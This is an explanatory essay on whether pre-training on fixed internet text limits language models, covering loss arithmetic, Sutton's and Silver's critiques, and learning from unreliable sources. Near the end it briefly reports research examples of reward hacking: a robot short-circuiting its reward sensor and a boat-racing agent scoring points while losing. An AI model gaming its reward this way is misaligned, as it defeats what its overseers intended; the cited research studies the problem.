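# Can pre-training on a fixed body of internet text lead language models to a dead end?

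## What is offline pre-training, and what would count as a dead end?

Pre-training is the first and longest stage of making a large language model, the kind of program behind chat products such as ChatGPT. Developers gather a very large collection of text (the corpus), much of it from the internet, and adjust the model until it predicts well how passages in the corpus continue. The stage is offline, meaning the model cannot change the corpus or add to it. Some prominent researchers regard language models as a dead end, but the phrase can mean several different things, and each needs its own evidence.

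### Predicting the next token

A language model handles text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate this with a toy vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", their model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again.

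During training, the model receives a passage from the corpus up to some point and assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. The training program looks up which token actually follows and computes the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. The loss is in bits when the logarithm is base 2. In the example, the loss is 1.18 bits if "all" comes next and 3.64 bits if "that" does. It would be zero if the model had given the actual token a probability of 1. The program then shifts the model's parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it, slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss. For the next prediction, the model always receives the corpus's own text, so a bad prediction never changes its later input.

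Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) describe a run of this kind in *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, for a fairly small model whose data and training code they released in full. The average loss fell to roughly 1.7 over 7.1 trillion tokens. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, that is about 2.5 bits per token, equivalent to giving the actual next token a probability of about 18% each time.

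The loss never falls to zero, because the same words can continue in more than one way. Suppose that 70% of the pages containing a certain sentence complete it with A and 30% with B, and that nothing earlier on the page shows which is coming. A model that gives A the probability q and B the rest has an average loss of

−0.7 log₂ q − 0.3 log₂ (1 − q).

This is 1 bit at q = 0.5, 1.10 bits at q = 0.9, and 2.00 bits at q = 0.99, because the loss is large each time B turns up when q is high. The minimum is about 0.88 bits, at exactly q = 0.7.

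*Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) shows that this holds in general by writing the loss as the sum of two parts. The first is the entropy of the text, the uncertainty that remains even when all the frequencies are known, and no model can reduce it. The second measures the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in the corpus, and it is zero only when the two agree for every context. A lemma in *LLM Biases* (2026) likewise shows that the best predictor for a context is the histogram of what followed it in the data. Real models only approach this minimum, because the function that turns their scores into probabilities never gives any token exactly zero, and because most long passages occur only once in a corpus, so the model has to generalise from similar ones.

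A 70/30 prediction is best only if the model cannot tell the pages apart. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) analyses a simple case in which some texts always give the correct answer and the rest give a random one. Suppose 40% of pages are truthful and there are two possible answers, of which A is correct. A then appears on all the truthful pages and half of the others, which makes 70% in total, and a model that cannot distinguish the pages again loses 0.88 bits on average. If the earlier text shows which kind of page it is, the best prediction is certainty in A on the truthful pages and 50/50 on the others, and the average loss drops to 0.60 bits. Minimising the loss therefore favours a model that recognises the kind of page. But the best predictions and the reduction in loss would be identical if the 40% of pages all repeated the same mistake while the others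 gave random answers, because the arithmetic does not depend on A being true.

Researchers describe pre-training both as supervised and as self-supervised. In supervised learning, a program learns from examples that someone has labeled with the right answer, such as photographs labeled with the name of the object. Thrampoulidis treats next-token prediction as supervised because it uses the same loss and every example has a definite answer. But "self-supervised" is the stricter term, because nobody has to label the examples. The "right" answer is the next word the author wrote. Jurafsky and Martin point out that this kind of training has no means of making the generated text true. In *Offline RL and Large Language Models*, Levine literally describes the result as a model of which keys people press at a computer.

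Developers use human judgement to choose the text. They usually start from snapshots of the web such as Common Crawl, remove duplicates, and run filters that often favour pages resembling Wikipedia or books, so a claim's share of a corpus can differ from its share of the internet. The Instella-MoE corpus also contains large amounts of mathematics and code, and some instructions with responses, so "internet text" only loosely describes what a 2026 model is trained on.

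### Learning from one's own actions

In reinforcement learning (RL), by contrast, a program called an agent takes actions in an environment. After acting, it receives an observation, which is information about its surroundings, and a numerical reward. Training makes the agent more likely to repeat actions that earned a high reward. An observation may not match the true state of the environment. For example, an agent that controls a heater might observe the reading of a faulty thermometer.

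RL is usually online, meaning that the learner's own actions produce the data it learns from. Ni's *Adaptive Policy Prior in the Era of Experience* illustrates the difference from offline learning with two slot-machine arms, each of which pays out with a fixed probability that the learner does not know. The offline learner has only a record of 100 earlier pulls, all on the first arm. It can estimate that arm's probability quite well, but the record contains nothing about the second arm, so studying the record for longer will not help. When Ni trained a group of models on such a record, their estimates agreed closely for the first arm but varied widely for the second. An online learner can learn about the second arm by pulling it a few times.

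Offline RL is easy to confuse with imitation learning. Levine's example is a technical support desk with a record of past conversations. One expert is friendly but weak on technical problems, and another is unfriendly but technically strong. Imitation learning trains a program to reply as the experts did in the same situation. Offline RL uses the recorded outcomes to estimate which replies led to success, and it can in principle combine the first expert's way of calming a customer with the second's knowledge of display drivers, even though neither expert did both in one conversation.

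Pre-training on text has no recorded rewards, so Ni classes it as self-supervised learning and "not offline RL". It has the same mathematical form as imitation learning. The simplest imitation method maximises the probability of the recorded action given the recorded situation. Next-token prediction does the same, with the next token as the action and the preceding text as the situation.

### From base model to product

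A model that has been through pre-training only is a base model. It continues text, and if someone types a question it may answer, or it may carry on with a list of further questions. Developers turn it into something more useful by post-training, which covers all later training. Liu and colleagues publish the size of each stage for Instella-MoE:

| Stage | Amount | What the model learns from | Type |
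| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training | 7.1 trillion tokens | Next tokens in web text, mathematics, code and science | Offline |
| Mid-training | About 100 billion tokens | Next tokens in text selected for science, code and reasoning | Offline |
| Long-context extension | About 214 billion tokens | Next tokens in long documents, then in mathematics and code | Offline |
| Supervised fine-tuning | About 2.9 million examples | Prompts with complete responses | Offline |
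| Preference tuning | 150,000 pairs | A stronger and a weaker response to the same prompt | Offline |
| Reinforcement learning | 29,800 prompts | Its own responses, with rewards from an automatic check | Online |
| Distillation | Its own responses | Scores that two teacher models give those responses | Online |

Mid-training is a fairly recent addition. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as preparation for RL that strengthens habits such as checking a result or going back after a wrong step. In both mid-training and long-context extension, the model still predicts tokens in a fixed collection, and Liu and colleagues call the resulting checkpoint "Base". The boundary between a base model and a finished one is a little blurred, since a 2026 base model has already been trained on many worked solutions and reasoning traces.

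Some post-training is also offline. In supervised fine-tuning the model imitates chosen examples, and in preference tuning it learns from pairs of responses that other models wrote beforehand. In the Instella-MoE pipeline the model starts to learn from its own output only at the RL stage, which ran for 1,400 steps of 512 responses each. Even if every response had reached the maximum length, this would be under 12 billion tokens, less than 0.2% of the pre-training text. The proportion may be very different at the largest companies. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, the public knows little about how developers make most of the advanced models.

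In RL from human feedback, the reward reflects which responses people prefer. A verifiable reward instead comes from an automatic check of the result, such as a software test or a comparison with a known answer. Training for Mellum 2, another 2026 model, ends with a stage of RL that uses verifiable rewards. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says the developers chose them because every prompt in that stage has an unambiguous check, so they did not need to train a separate model of what people like. OpenAI states that its reasoning models learn through RL to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer.

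The products people use are a further step away from the base model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, filters and web access. Such a product can look things up while it answers. This is not continual learning, which means lasting learning while a system is in use, because a prompt or a web page changes the model's input but not its parameters. "Pre-training alone" therefore describes a base model, and a finding about base models does not necessarily apply to ChatGPT.

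### Three meanings of "dead end"

One kind of dead end is a knowledge ceiling, where the model cannot come to know more than the people who wrote its corpus. Ni states a limit of this sort, writing that any agent that learns from a fixed dataset and then acts without further adaptation is "capped by the dataset's knowledge". A model can know more than any single writer just by combining what different people wrote, but to know more than all of them together it has to reach something none of them knew. The clearest evidence against a ceiling at their combined knowledge would be a base model that correctly answers a question whose answer none of the writers knew. Experimenters would have to search the corpus to rule out copying, which is possible only if the developers have released it. Evidence for a ceiling would be base models whose accuracy levels off at that of the writers, even as the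 models get larger and train on more text from the same people.

"Dead end" can also mean locked-in error, where the model learns false claims from its corpus and cannot correct them. An experimenter can test for this by planting a false claim in a corpus at a known frequency, training a model on that corpus and prompting it about the claim in many contexts. A single false completion is weak evidence, since a good predictor should continue a conspiracy theorist's page with more conspiracy theories. The evidence would be stronger if the model also repeated the falsehood where the context calls for a correct answer, and did so even though other text in the corpus contradicts it. Whether the model can correct the error also depends on whether it has only text, as a base model does, or can also run a test or look up a measurement, as a product may. Evidence about locked-in error does not settle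 whether there is a knowledge ceiling, because a model might surpass the people who wrote its training text at arithmetic while repeating their mistakes about history.

The broadest of the three claims is that pre-training is a wrong foundation, a poor starting point even for systems that later learn from experience. This claim is about the whole pipeline, so the failures of base models are only indirect evidence for it. A direct test would give the same later training to two systems, only one of which starts from a pre-trained model, and compare how far each gets with the same total resources. The test would have to run for a long time, because a starting point that helps at first could still limit a system later. The claim would be supported if the pre-trained system stopped improving while the other continued, and weakened if the pre-trained system kept its lead or the other never learned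 much with a practical amount of resources.

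## How does the argument for a dead end run?

The full argument combines claims that different researchers have made separately. In its strongest form it has four premises:

1. The pre-training loss is lowest when a model matches its corpus, whether or not the corpus matches the world.
2. The corpus contains many falsehoods, and true claims do not stand out by appearing more often.
3. A learner that cannot act cannot find out which claims are false.
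4. Later training cannot repair what the model learned in this way.

In 2002, for example, an American student, Britney Gallivan, folded a very long strip of paper in half twelve times, yet many people say that nobody can fold a piece of paper in half more than seven times. A model can lower its loss by repeating this false claim wherever people repeat it. If the claim appears more often than the correction, counting pages will not expose the error, and the model cannot test the claim by folding paper. If the people who later rate its answers also believe the claim, their ratings will reinforce it.

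The three senses of "dead end" depend on different parts of this argument. The case for a knowledge ceiling applies even if every page were true, because matching the text would only reproduce what people had written, and a learner that cannot act could not discover more. Locked-in error also depends on the text containing falsehoods and on the claim that a learner cannot identify them without acting. The wrong-foundation view depends on the claim that later training cannot repair the damage, because the rest of the argument is only about base models.

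The claim about acting could mean only that a reader cannot run experiments, which is true of offline learning by definition. But the argument depends on the stronger claim that reading alone can never reveal which statements are false. Historians cannot visit the past, yet they find errors by comparing documents whose authors never met, or by noticing a word that nobody used at the supposed date. However, historians also bring to their reading what they know from living in the world, so they have anchors, meaning facts they can check independently of their sources. Much of the disagreement is about whether anything in a corpus can serve as an anchor for a model that has only read. The comparison between pre-training and an agent that receives mostly false observations depends on the same question.

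### If every text on a subject were wrong

Sceptics have posed the worry about locked-in error as a challenge in which someone replaces all the text about the origin of life in a corpus with plausible but subtly wrong theories. They expect that a model pre-trained on this corpus would simply repeat the theories, and they conclude that language models imitate people in such fields without thinking critically.

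The prediction is probably right, but the conclusion doesn't easily follow from it. A student who had only those books would very likely repeat the theories too, and few students could test a theory of how life began. Also, all the text in the example supports the false theories, whereas real internet text includes corrections to many false claims.

The replacement also covers only one subject. Suppose one of the false theories required a molecule to survive for years in hot water, while the untouched chemistry pages reported that it breaks down within hours. A careful reader could notice the conflict without doing any experiment. Making the theories "subtly" wrong removes most of these conflicts, but then a human reader would also find little evidence of the error in the text. People could still eventually go to a laboratory or collect rocks, which a base model cannot do.

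### When better prediction stops bringing more truth

For much of pre-training, a model gains knowledge as it gets better at prediction. Suppose 99% of the pages containing "5 + 4 =" continue with 9, and the rest continue with the other nine digits equally often. A model that gives all ten digits the same probability has a loss of 3.32 bits. Learning the right answer lowers the loss to about 0.11 bits. To do well on sums that don't appear in the corpus, the model has to learn to add.

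Once the model has learned the general rules, what remains to be learned is where people go wrong, and better prediction no longer means more correct answers. Suppose 20% of the pages about paper folding give the correct answer and 80% give the popular rule, and nothing else on a page shows which it will give. A half-trained model might have learned from physics pages that the limit depends on the paper's length and thickness, and so assign the correct answer a probability of 90%. Its average loss on these pages would be 2.69 bits. Further training would push that probability down towards 20%, where the loss is 0.72 bits, so the model would predict the pages better but give the correct answer less often.

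A model might even have knowledge that it doesn't express. Suppose a model had worked out the cause of Alzheimer's disease from thousands of medical papers. After the words "The cause of Alzheimer's disease is", its best prediction would still be that scientists do not fully understand it, because that is what people write today. Presenting the prompt as a page from a 2050 textbook would not help much, since pages of that kind in today's corpora are mostly fiction or speculation. The example is weaker evidence of a dead end than it seems, though, because later training might bring out knowledge already in the parameters, or researchers might find it by examining the model's internal activity.

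How far predicting text differs from learning the truth also depends on the corpus. If every author had known about Gallivan's twelve folds, the same loss would have pushed the model towards the correct answer. If the authors had known far more than people currently do, a model could learn far more by predicting their text. The objection is therefore to predicting this particular text, and it relies heavily on the premise that falsehoods are common and that how often a claim appears does not show whether it is false. Even if both parts of that premise are correct, something else, such as the kind of page a claim appears on, could still separate true claims from false ones.

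### Sutton's case: no goal and no ground truth

Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning and won the 2024 Turing Award, makes a different argument, which would apply even to a corpus without errors. In the September 2025 podcast episode *Richard Sutton*, he told Dwarkesh Patel that language models mimic people but lack the model of the world that people have. By a model of the world, he means the ability to predict what will happen. He said a language model can predict only what a person would say.

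Patel replied that anyone can ask a model what a user is likely to say next and get a prediction. Sutton agreed that the model would answer but denied that the answer was a prediction in any substantive sense, because the model would not be surprised by a different reply and would not change as a result. When Patel objected that next-token prediction means predicting and then updating on the surprise, Sutton answered that the next token is what the model should say, not the world's response to something the model did.

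The argument mixes two complaints. One is that learning stops when developers release the model, which is generally true. The other is that the model never sees the consequences of its own actions, which is true of pre-training because it is offline. But pre-training changes the model after every bad prediction. The text also includes both sides of many conversations, so the model has to predict how people reply to each other. Sutton describes the next token as an action, which fits a model writing an answer better than a model in pre-training.

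Sutton's more fundamental claim is that language models have no "ground truth" to learn from. Defenders of these models often say that pre-training supplies a good prior, meaning initial beliefs that later experience can correct. Sutton thinks these beliefs can't be a prior, because there is no truth to check them against. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that gets reward, so an agent can find out whether a hint from a person was good. A language model in conversation gets no feedback about what it should have said, and without a goal, he argues, one thing to say is no more right than another.

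Sutton prefers agents whose knowledge is about their own stream of actions, sensations and rewards. Such an agent might believe that turning a handle opens a door, and can test this by turning the handle. He concludes that language models start "in the wrong place". His argument supports the claims about matching text and about learning without acting, but not the premise about falsehoods, because he never argues that the internet contains too much misinformation.

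It does not seem to follow, though, that a model has no prior knowledge because its training has no ground truth. A model's beliefs about chemistry can be right or wrong even if nothing in pre-training compares them with a chemical reaction. Sutton is right that pre-training lacks this comparison, but Patel suggested that later training could provide it.

Other critics of the interview object that Sutton's distinctions do not match what language models do. Some of the disagreement is about definitions. Sutton uses the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, and he does not count next-token prediction as a goal because it does not change the outside world. By these definitions a base model has no goals and is not intelligent, but it doesn't follow that the model will fail at any particular task. The critics complain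 that when a model does something people said it could never do because it lacked some essential property, those people tend not to change their minds.

Patel gave the example of a language model that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and so seemed to have the goal of solving problems. Sutton replied that mathematics is more like computation or planning, whereas an agent has to learn how the physical world responds to its actions. He also said that nobody really knows what information these models have received, which makes their successes hard to interpret. That is a fair warning, but it also makes his own claim harder to test. The critics' objection is strong against Sutton's use of words like "goal" and "intelligence", but much weaker against his point that a released model stops learning. Some of the same critics think a system that keeps learning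 from interaction might well be better.

### Silver's case: the limits of human knowledge

David Silver, a former student of Sutton's who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, is mainly concerned with a knowledge ceiling. On a podcast in April 2025, he called language models powerful but constrained by human knowledge, and said AI systems will have to "figure things out for themselves" to go beyond it (Kahn, 2026, *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*).

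Silver and Sutton made the argument together in a 2025 paper, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They want agents to act in the world and use the results to check their assumptions. Without this, they write in a passage quoted in TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025), an agent will become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". Such an agent would also keep repeating people's mistakes, which their example of models trained on the text of earlier centuries illustrates. They also doubt that human language is the best medium for thinking, and expect a system that learns from experience to find more efficient ones.

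Rust (2026) reports in *The Shape of the Ask* that Silver restated this view in a WIRED interview published on 27 April 2026. According to Rust, Silver still regards dependence on human data as a fundamental limit and expects the next major advance to come from systems that learn through action, trial and error, and simulated experience.

Rust objects, drawing on psychology, that the world is too complex for any mind to take in whole, so a learner has to know what to pay attention to. Children learn this from the people around them, and more experience would not by itself teach it. This suggests that human knowledge can help a learner make sense of experience, though it doesn't show that an agent needs to read the internet.

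### Whether later training can repair the damage

Post-training often relies on people to judge a model's responses, and Kahn points out that their judgement can be wrong. His example is move 37 in the second game of AlphaGo's 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. The experts commenting on the game were sure the move was a mistake, but it proved key to AlphaGo's win. If such experts had rated moves during training, they might have taught the program to avoid this one.

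But move 37 is weak evidence against training on human data, because AlphaGo began by imitating human games. It then went beyond them by playing against itself with a reward for winning. The example is therefore stronger evidence against relying on human raters than against starting from human data. It also doesn't show what would happen in subjects such as history, where no program can check an answer the way it can check who won a game of Go.

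Developers can also use programs to generate synthetic data and add it to the corpus. Sutton called this a big mistake on the 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, because any simulated world will be far simpler than the real one. Khurram Javed, his co-founder at Oak Lab, added that someone has to decide which synthetic data is good. Engineers who wanted a drone to navigate by echolocation, for example, would first need experts who understood the problem well enough to generate the right data.

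The host, Sonya Huang, brought up self-driving car companies that train mainly in simulation. Javed was sure that their engineers had repeatedly compared the simulation with the real world and corrected it. He objected that this takes a large team of engineers, and asked why the agent could not make the corrections itself. But if people can check a simulation against the real world, they can also correct at least some of what a model has learned.

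Sutton came close to conceding this. He said the knowledge in a language model stays correct because people did a lot of post-training, made sure it was correct and then froze it. He objects to the freezing. Under what he and Javed call the big world hypothesis, the world is vastly more complex than any agent, so an agent's knowledge is always a rough approximation and the agent has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it meets. Javed compared this with people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. At first they cannot walk, but over two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet, replacing a method that had worked for 20 years. A released language model, by contrast, keeps the same parameters even when its information has gone out of date.

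Javed agreed that Cursor, a coding tool, is an exception because its developers update its code-completion model with data from users, but he considers this an inefficient way to teach a model something specific. The Decoder reported in January 2026 that Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models, also sees continuous learning as one of the last missing pieces. This criticism concerns what happens after training, so someone could accept all of it and still begin with pre-training on text.

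Javed told Sequoia Capital that developers can do as much pre-training as they want, as long as the model goes on learning afterwards. But he doesn't think they could simply continue training an existing model, because updating a network on a single new example tends to damage what it already knows, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

Part of Javed and Sutton's remedy is to give each parameter its own step size, which controls how far an update moves it. Most step sizes would be tiny, so a new example would substantially change only a few parameters. The network has to learn suitable step sizes while it learns everything else, which is why Javed would train a new foundation model from scratch. He is in effect arguing that today's networks are the wrong foundation, though he doesn't object to the text they are trained on.

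Sutton's own argument for avoiding human data rests largely on the history of AI research. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he argued that methods that scale with computation eventually overtake those that depend on built-in human knowledge. He told Patel that starting with human knowledge doesn't have to be bad, but in practice always has been. He suggested that researchers become psychologically locked into the approach, though he said this was speculation. He also pointed to AlphaZero, which improved on AlphaGo by learning without human knowledge.

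Go is a very favourable case, however, because its rules are exact and a program can play millions of games against itself, whereas nobody can run millions of medical trials. A pattern like this may justify pursuing another method, but it cannot show that later training is unable to repair a pre-trained model.

Human learning gives some reason to doubt that the pattern will hold everywhere. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's example of seal hunting in the Arctic, where nobody could work out the whole process alone, from preparing the bait to making the meat safe to eat, so young hunters have to begin by imitating their elders. Sutton agreed, but called such imitation a small addition to the trial-and-error learning that people share with other animals. Patel had earlier said that researchers should try to understand what makes humans special, since no other animal can go to the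 moon or make semiconductors. Sutton had replied that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. Their goals partly differed, since Sutton wants to explain what animals have in common, while Patel wants to reproduce what only people have done.

Silver has now founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to build a system without the human starting point. Sequoia Capital's announcement of its investment, *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, describes the plan as reinforcement learning with "no pre-training, no human data". This is an investor's account of what the company hopes to do, so it is not evidence that the method works. If the system eventually does well outside games, and a pre-trained system with the same resources does not get as far, that will count in favour of the wrong-foundation view.

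## Is pre-training like putting an agent in a world of mostly false observations?

One argument that pre-training can lock in errors compares a language model to a reinforcement-learning agent with misleading sensors. Suppose an agent moves around a simulated house and most of its observations are false. It sees an open door as closed and a shelf of food as empty. According to the argument, this agent would form a wrong picture of the house however long it stayed there. A model in pre-training receives only text, much of it false, so it should likewise end up with a wrong picture of the world.

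The agent may cope better than the argument assumes, though, and a web page is not much like a sensor reading.

### Matching the parts

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, give an exact model of an agent that receives false observations. When the environment is in state s, the agent observes ν(s), which may differ from s, and chooses its action from that. The next state and the reward still depend on the true state and the action. For example, if a car's GPS reading is a few metres off, whether the car hits a wall still depends on its real position.

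| Part | Agent with false observations | Model in pre-training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State | The true layout of the house | The world that the authors wrote about |
| Observation | A sensor reading, usually false | A passage of text, often false about its subject |
| Action | A move, which affects what the agent sees next | None, since a prediction doesn't affect the next passage |
| Reward | Depends on the true state and the action | None, since the loss only compares the prediction with the text |

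Web pages don't match the false observations in this comparison well, because a page that makes a false claim is still a true observation of what someone wrote. If a model learns to predict pages that say nobody can fold paper more than seven times, it has learned something true about people. A defender of the comparison could reply that users ask about paper, not about the people who write about it. That seems fair, but then each page is more like a witness's testimony, and the question is how much a learner can infer from unreliable witnesses.

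The two cases also differ in actions and rewards. The agent has an advantage because it can try to walk through the door, while a model in pre-training can't try anything. This is the same problem Sutton describes when he complains about the lack of ground truth.

According to The Decoder, researchers at Meta FAIR and New York University call text a lossy compression of reality and liken language models to the prisoners in Plato's cave, who describe shadows without ever seeing the objects that cast them. Shadows are incomplete rather than false, though. A prisoner who sees only shadows doesn't know what colour the objects are, whereas someone who receives false reports may be sure of the wrong colour.

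### What the agent could learn

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the danger with an environment of three states. The best policy is to take action 2 in state 1, and action 1 in states 2 and 3. The agent sees state 2 when it is in state 1, and sees state 1 when it is in either of the others, so every observation is false. If it follows the policy that would be best with true observations, it takes the wrong action every time and earns nothing, which is worse than acting at random.

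But that policy was the best one for different observations. If the agent instead learns from the beginning with these false observations, and the rule that produces them never changes, it can discover that action 2 is rewarded when it sees state 2, and action 1 when it sees state 1. It then takes the right action in all three states and gets as much reward as an agent with perfect sensors, even though it has the wrong names for the states.

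If each true state produces a distinct false observation, an agent that knows the rule can also recover the true state by inverting it, as *Regret-Based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes. The problem is much harder if the false observations adapt to the agent. When an adversary always picks the most damaging observations allowed, Zhang and colleagues prove that there may be no policy that is best in every state. Memory can help, because a false observation may not fit with what came before. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) found in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* that policies with memory can be more robust.

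An agent can also notice that something is wrong when its reward suddenly falls, but this only works for errors that lower the reward. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) describes a stealthier attack that keeps the task reward high while making the agent break its safety limits more often.

An agent whose observations are mostly false can still succeed when the falsehoods follow a stable rule and the reward depends on the true state. A model in pre-training has no such reward, so in this respect it is worse off than the agent.

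### How much is an unreliable report worth?

Take a yes/no question, with both answers equally likely in advance, and a source that gives the wrong answer with probability e. One report from this source carries 1 − H(e) bits of information, where

H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂ (1 − e).

At e = 0.5 the report carries no information, because it is no more accurate than a coin toss. At e = 0.7 it carries about 0.12 bits, and at e = 0.9 about 0.53 bits, the same as at e = 0.1. If you know that a source is wrong nine times out of ten, you can believe the opposite of what it reports and be right nine times out of ten.

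Suppose ten independent sources answer the question, and seven say A. If the reader knows that e is 0.3, each report for A multiplies the odds on A by 0.7/0.3, and each report against A divides them by the same amount. Together the reports multiply the odds by (7/3)⁴, or about 30, so A is about 97% likely. If the reader knows that e is 0.7, the odds are reversed and A is about 3% likely. If the reader thinks the two error rates are equally likely, the probability of A is 50%, the same as before the reports.

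More reports of this kind don't help. If 7,000 of 10,000 sources say A, the reader can be almost certain that either A is true and the sources are wrong 30% of the time, or A is false and they are wrong 70% of the time. But these two possibilities remain equally likely. The reader can't choose between them because the sources' reliability is unknown, not because some of the reports are false.

Researchers who combine answers from crowds of online workers use the same arithmetic. *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (2016) assigns each worker a number θ, equal to 1 − 2e in the notation above, and weights the worker's answers by ln((1 + θ)/(1 − θ)). The weight is about 0.85 for someone who errs 30% of the time, zero for someone who guesses, and about −0.85 for someone who errs 70% of the time, whose answers therefore count as votes for the opposite answer.

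Yes/no questions are a hard case because they have only one wrong answer, so all the false reports agree. With L possible answers, *Cheaper and Better* (2015) gives zero weight to a worker whose accuracy is 1/L, the same as random guessing. Suppose a question has ten possible answers and each source is right only 30% of the time, with its errors spread evenly over the other nine. Each wrong answer then appears in fewer than 8% of the reports, so the right answer is the most common one even though most reports are false.

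This works only if the wrong answers differ from one another, but on paper folding nearly everyone who is wrong gives the same number. The calculations also assume that sources make their mistakes independently. If the seven pages that say A all copied one original, the reader has only one independent report for A and three against it. With an error rate of 30%, the probability of A then falls from 97% to about 16%.

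### Breaking the tie

A reader can learn a surprising amount just by comparing sources with each other. Suppose three sources answer thousands of yes/no questions, and the reader never learns a single correct answer. Sources 1 and 2 agree 74% of the time, 1 and 3 agree 58% of the time, and 2 and 3 agree 56% of the time. If they err independently, any two of them agree at a rate of (1 + θθ′)/2, where θ and θ′ describe the two sources. The three products are therefore 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12, which gives

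θ₁² = (0.48 × 0.16) / 0.12 = 0.64.

So θ₁ is either 0.8 or −0.8, and source 1 errs either 10% or 90% of the time. The same method gives 20% or 80% for source 2, and 40% or 60% for source 3. Because all the products are positive, the three sources are either all better than chance or all worse. The reader needs only one more bit of information to know how reliable each source is.

*Efficient Online Crowdsourcing with Complex Annotations* (2024) applies a similar idea to more complicated answers. It estimates a worker's hidden competence from how similar their answers are, on average, to everyone else's. This estimate is useful if good workers' answers resemble each other more than bad workers' answers do.

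But comparing sources can't supply the missing bit. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves a similar result for agents whose rewards may be false. Suppose true rewards in one world lie between 0 and 1. A second world replaces each true reward r with 1 − r and changes the errors so that the agent observes the same rewards. The agent receives identical data in both worlds, even though good outcomes in the first are bad in the second.

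Everitt and colleagues give the example of a household robot that finds it gets the maximum reward by standing in the shower, where water short-circuits its reward sensor. The robot might suspect that this reward is false and bake cakes instead. But for all it can tell, the reward for cakes is the false one, and a reward can settle the question only if it is itself reliable. They also mention an agent trained on a boat-racing game that got a high reward by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets while losing every race.

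An anchor can supply the missing bit with very little data. In the earlier example, ten sources had an error rate that was equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7. If they also answered a question that the reader can check, and seven of them were right, an error rate of 0.3 becomes about 97% likely and the probability of A rises from 50% to about 94%. If seven were wrong, the probability of A falls to about 6%. Crowdsourcing projects often include control questions with known answers for this reason.

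*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) shows that a few checked facts can also help when most of the data are bad. Only a fraction α of the data is genuine, and an adversary may have chosen the rest. When α is one half, the fake data could be a shifted copy of the genuine data, and no method could tell from the data alone which half was genuine. A learner could still give two candidate answers and guarantee that one of them is accurate, and a few checked facts could then show which one.

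When α is smaller, the learner can often produce a longer list with the same guarantee. The number of verified data points it needs to choose among m candidates grows only with log m, so going from ten candidates to a thousand would roughly triple that number. The approach works because false data that resemble the genuine data do little harm, and false data that differ greatly from them form a separate cluster.

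Later work extends these results. *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) shows that a learner can still find a simple cut-off rule when most crowd workers are adversarial. But *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out that earlier methods produced lists of fairly inaccurate candidates, so the learner's final answer was inaccurate too. All these results concern averages, clusters and other well-defined quantities, and assume the genuine data have some regular structure. They show that learning from mostly false data is possible in principle, but not that next-token prediction does it.

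People often break the tie with a prior belief that witnesses are more often right than wrong. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, a paper on how independent reports support each other, includes this assumption by defining a source as "better than a randomizer, but short of being a truth-teller", which rules out error rates above 0.5 for yes/no reports.

Palonen (2016) argues in *A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events* that when many people report the same common event, their agreement is evidence that testimony is fairly reliable, which should also make us more willing to believe a report of an uncommon event. Agreement is evidence against everyone guessing, but witnesses who all made the same mistake would also agree, so the argument still assumes that shared mistakes are unlikely.

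How strongly the reader holds this prior belief matters a lot. If the reader gives an 80% probability to an error rate of 0.3 and 20% to 0.7, and seven out of ten reports support A, then A is about 78% likely. With more reports in the same proportion, the probability approaches 80% but never exceeds it.

### What a reader of text has to go on

The pre-training loss depends only on the text, so it can't break the tie. As Levine points out, the right answer to a maths problem is more likely than a wrong one only because people type wrong answers less often.

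A newly initialised network presumably encodes no assumption about whether people are mostly right. Developers partly make up for this by filtering the corpus to favour reference works and by rewarding correct answers in post-training. In both cases, someone outside the corpus judges which text to trust.

The corpus gives a reader many chances to compare sources. It includes server logs, laboratory reports and court records as well as opinions, and the same event may appear in several of them. An agent with bad sensors may lack this advantage. Everitt and colleagues point out that an ordinary RL agent learns the reward of a state only by being in it, so nothing contradicts a falsely high reward. Someone who reads stories, however, can learn about such a state from people who are not in it. Everitt and colleagues conclude that learning values from stories is one of the safest methods they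 consider.

They also prove that an agent can learn the true rewards if it observes each state either from a state it knows is safe or from more than 2q different states, where q is the maximum number of states that give false reports. With more than 2q states, most of the reports must be true. Without a known safe state, the proof relies on this majority, so it doesn't cover a world where most reports are false.

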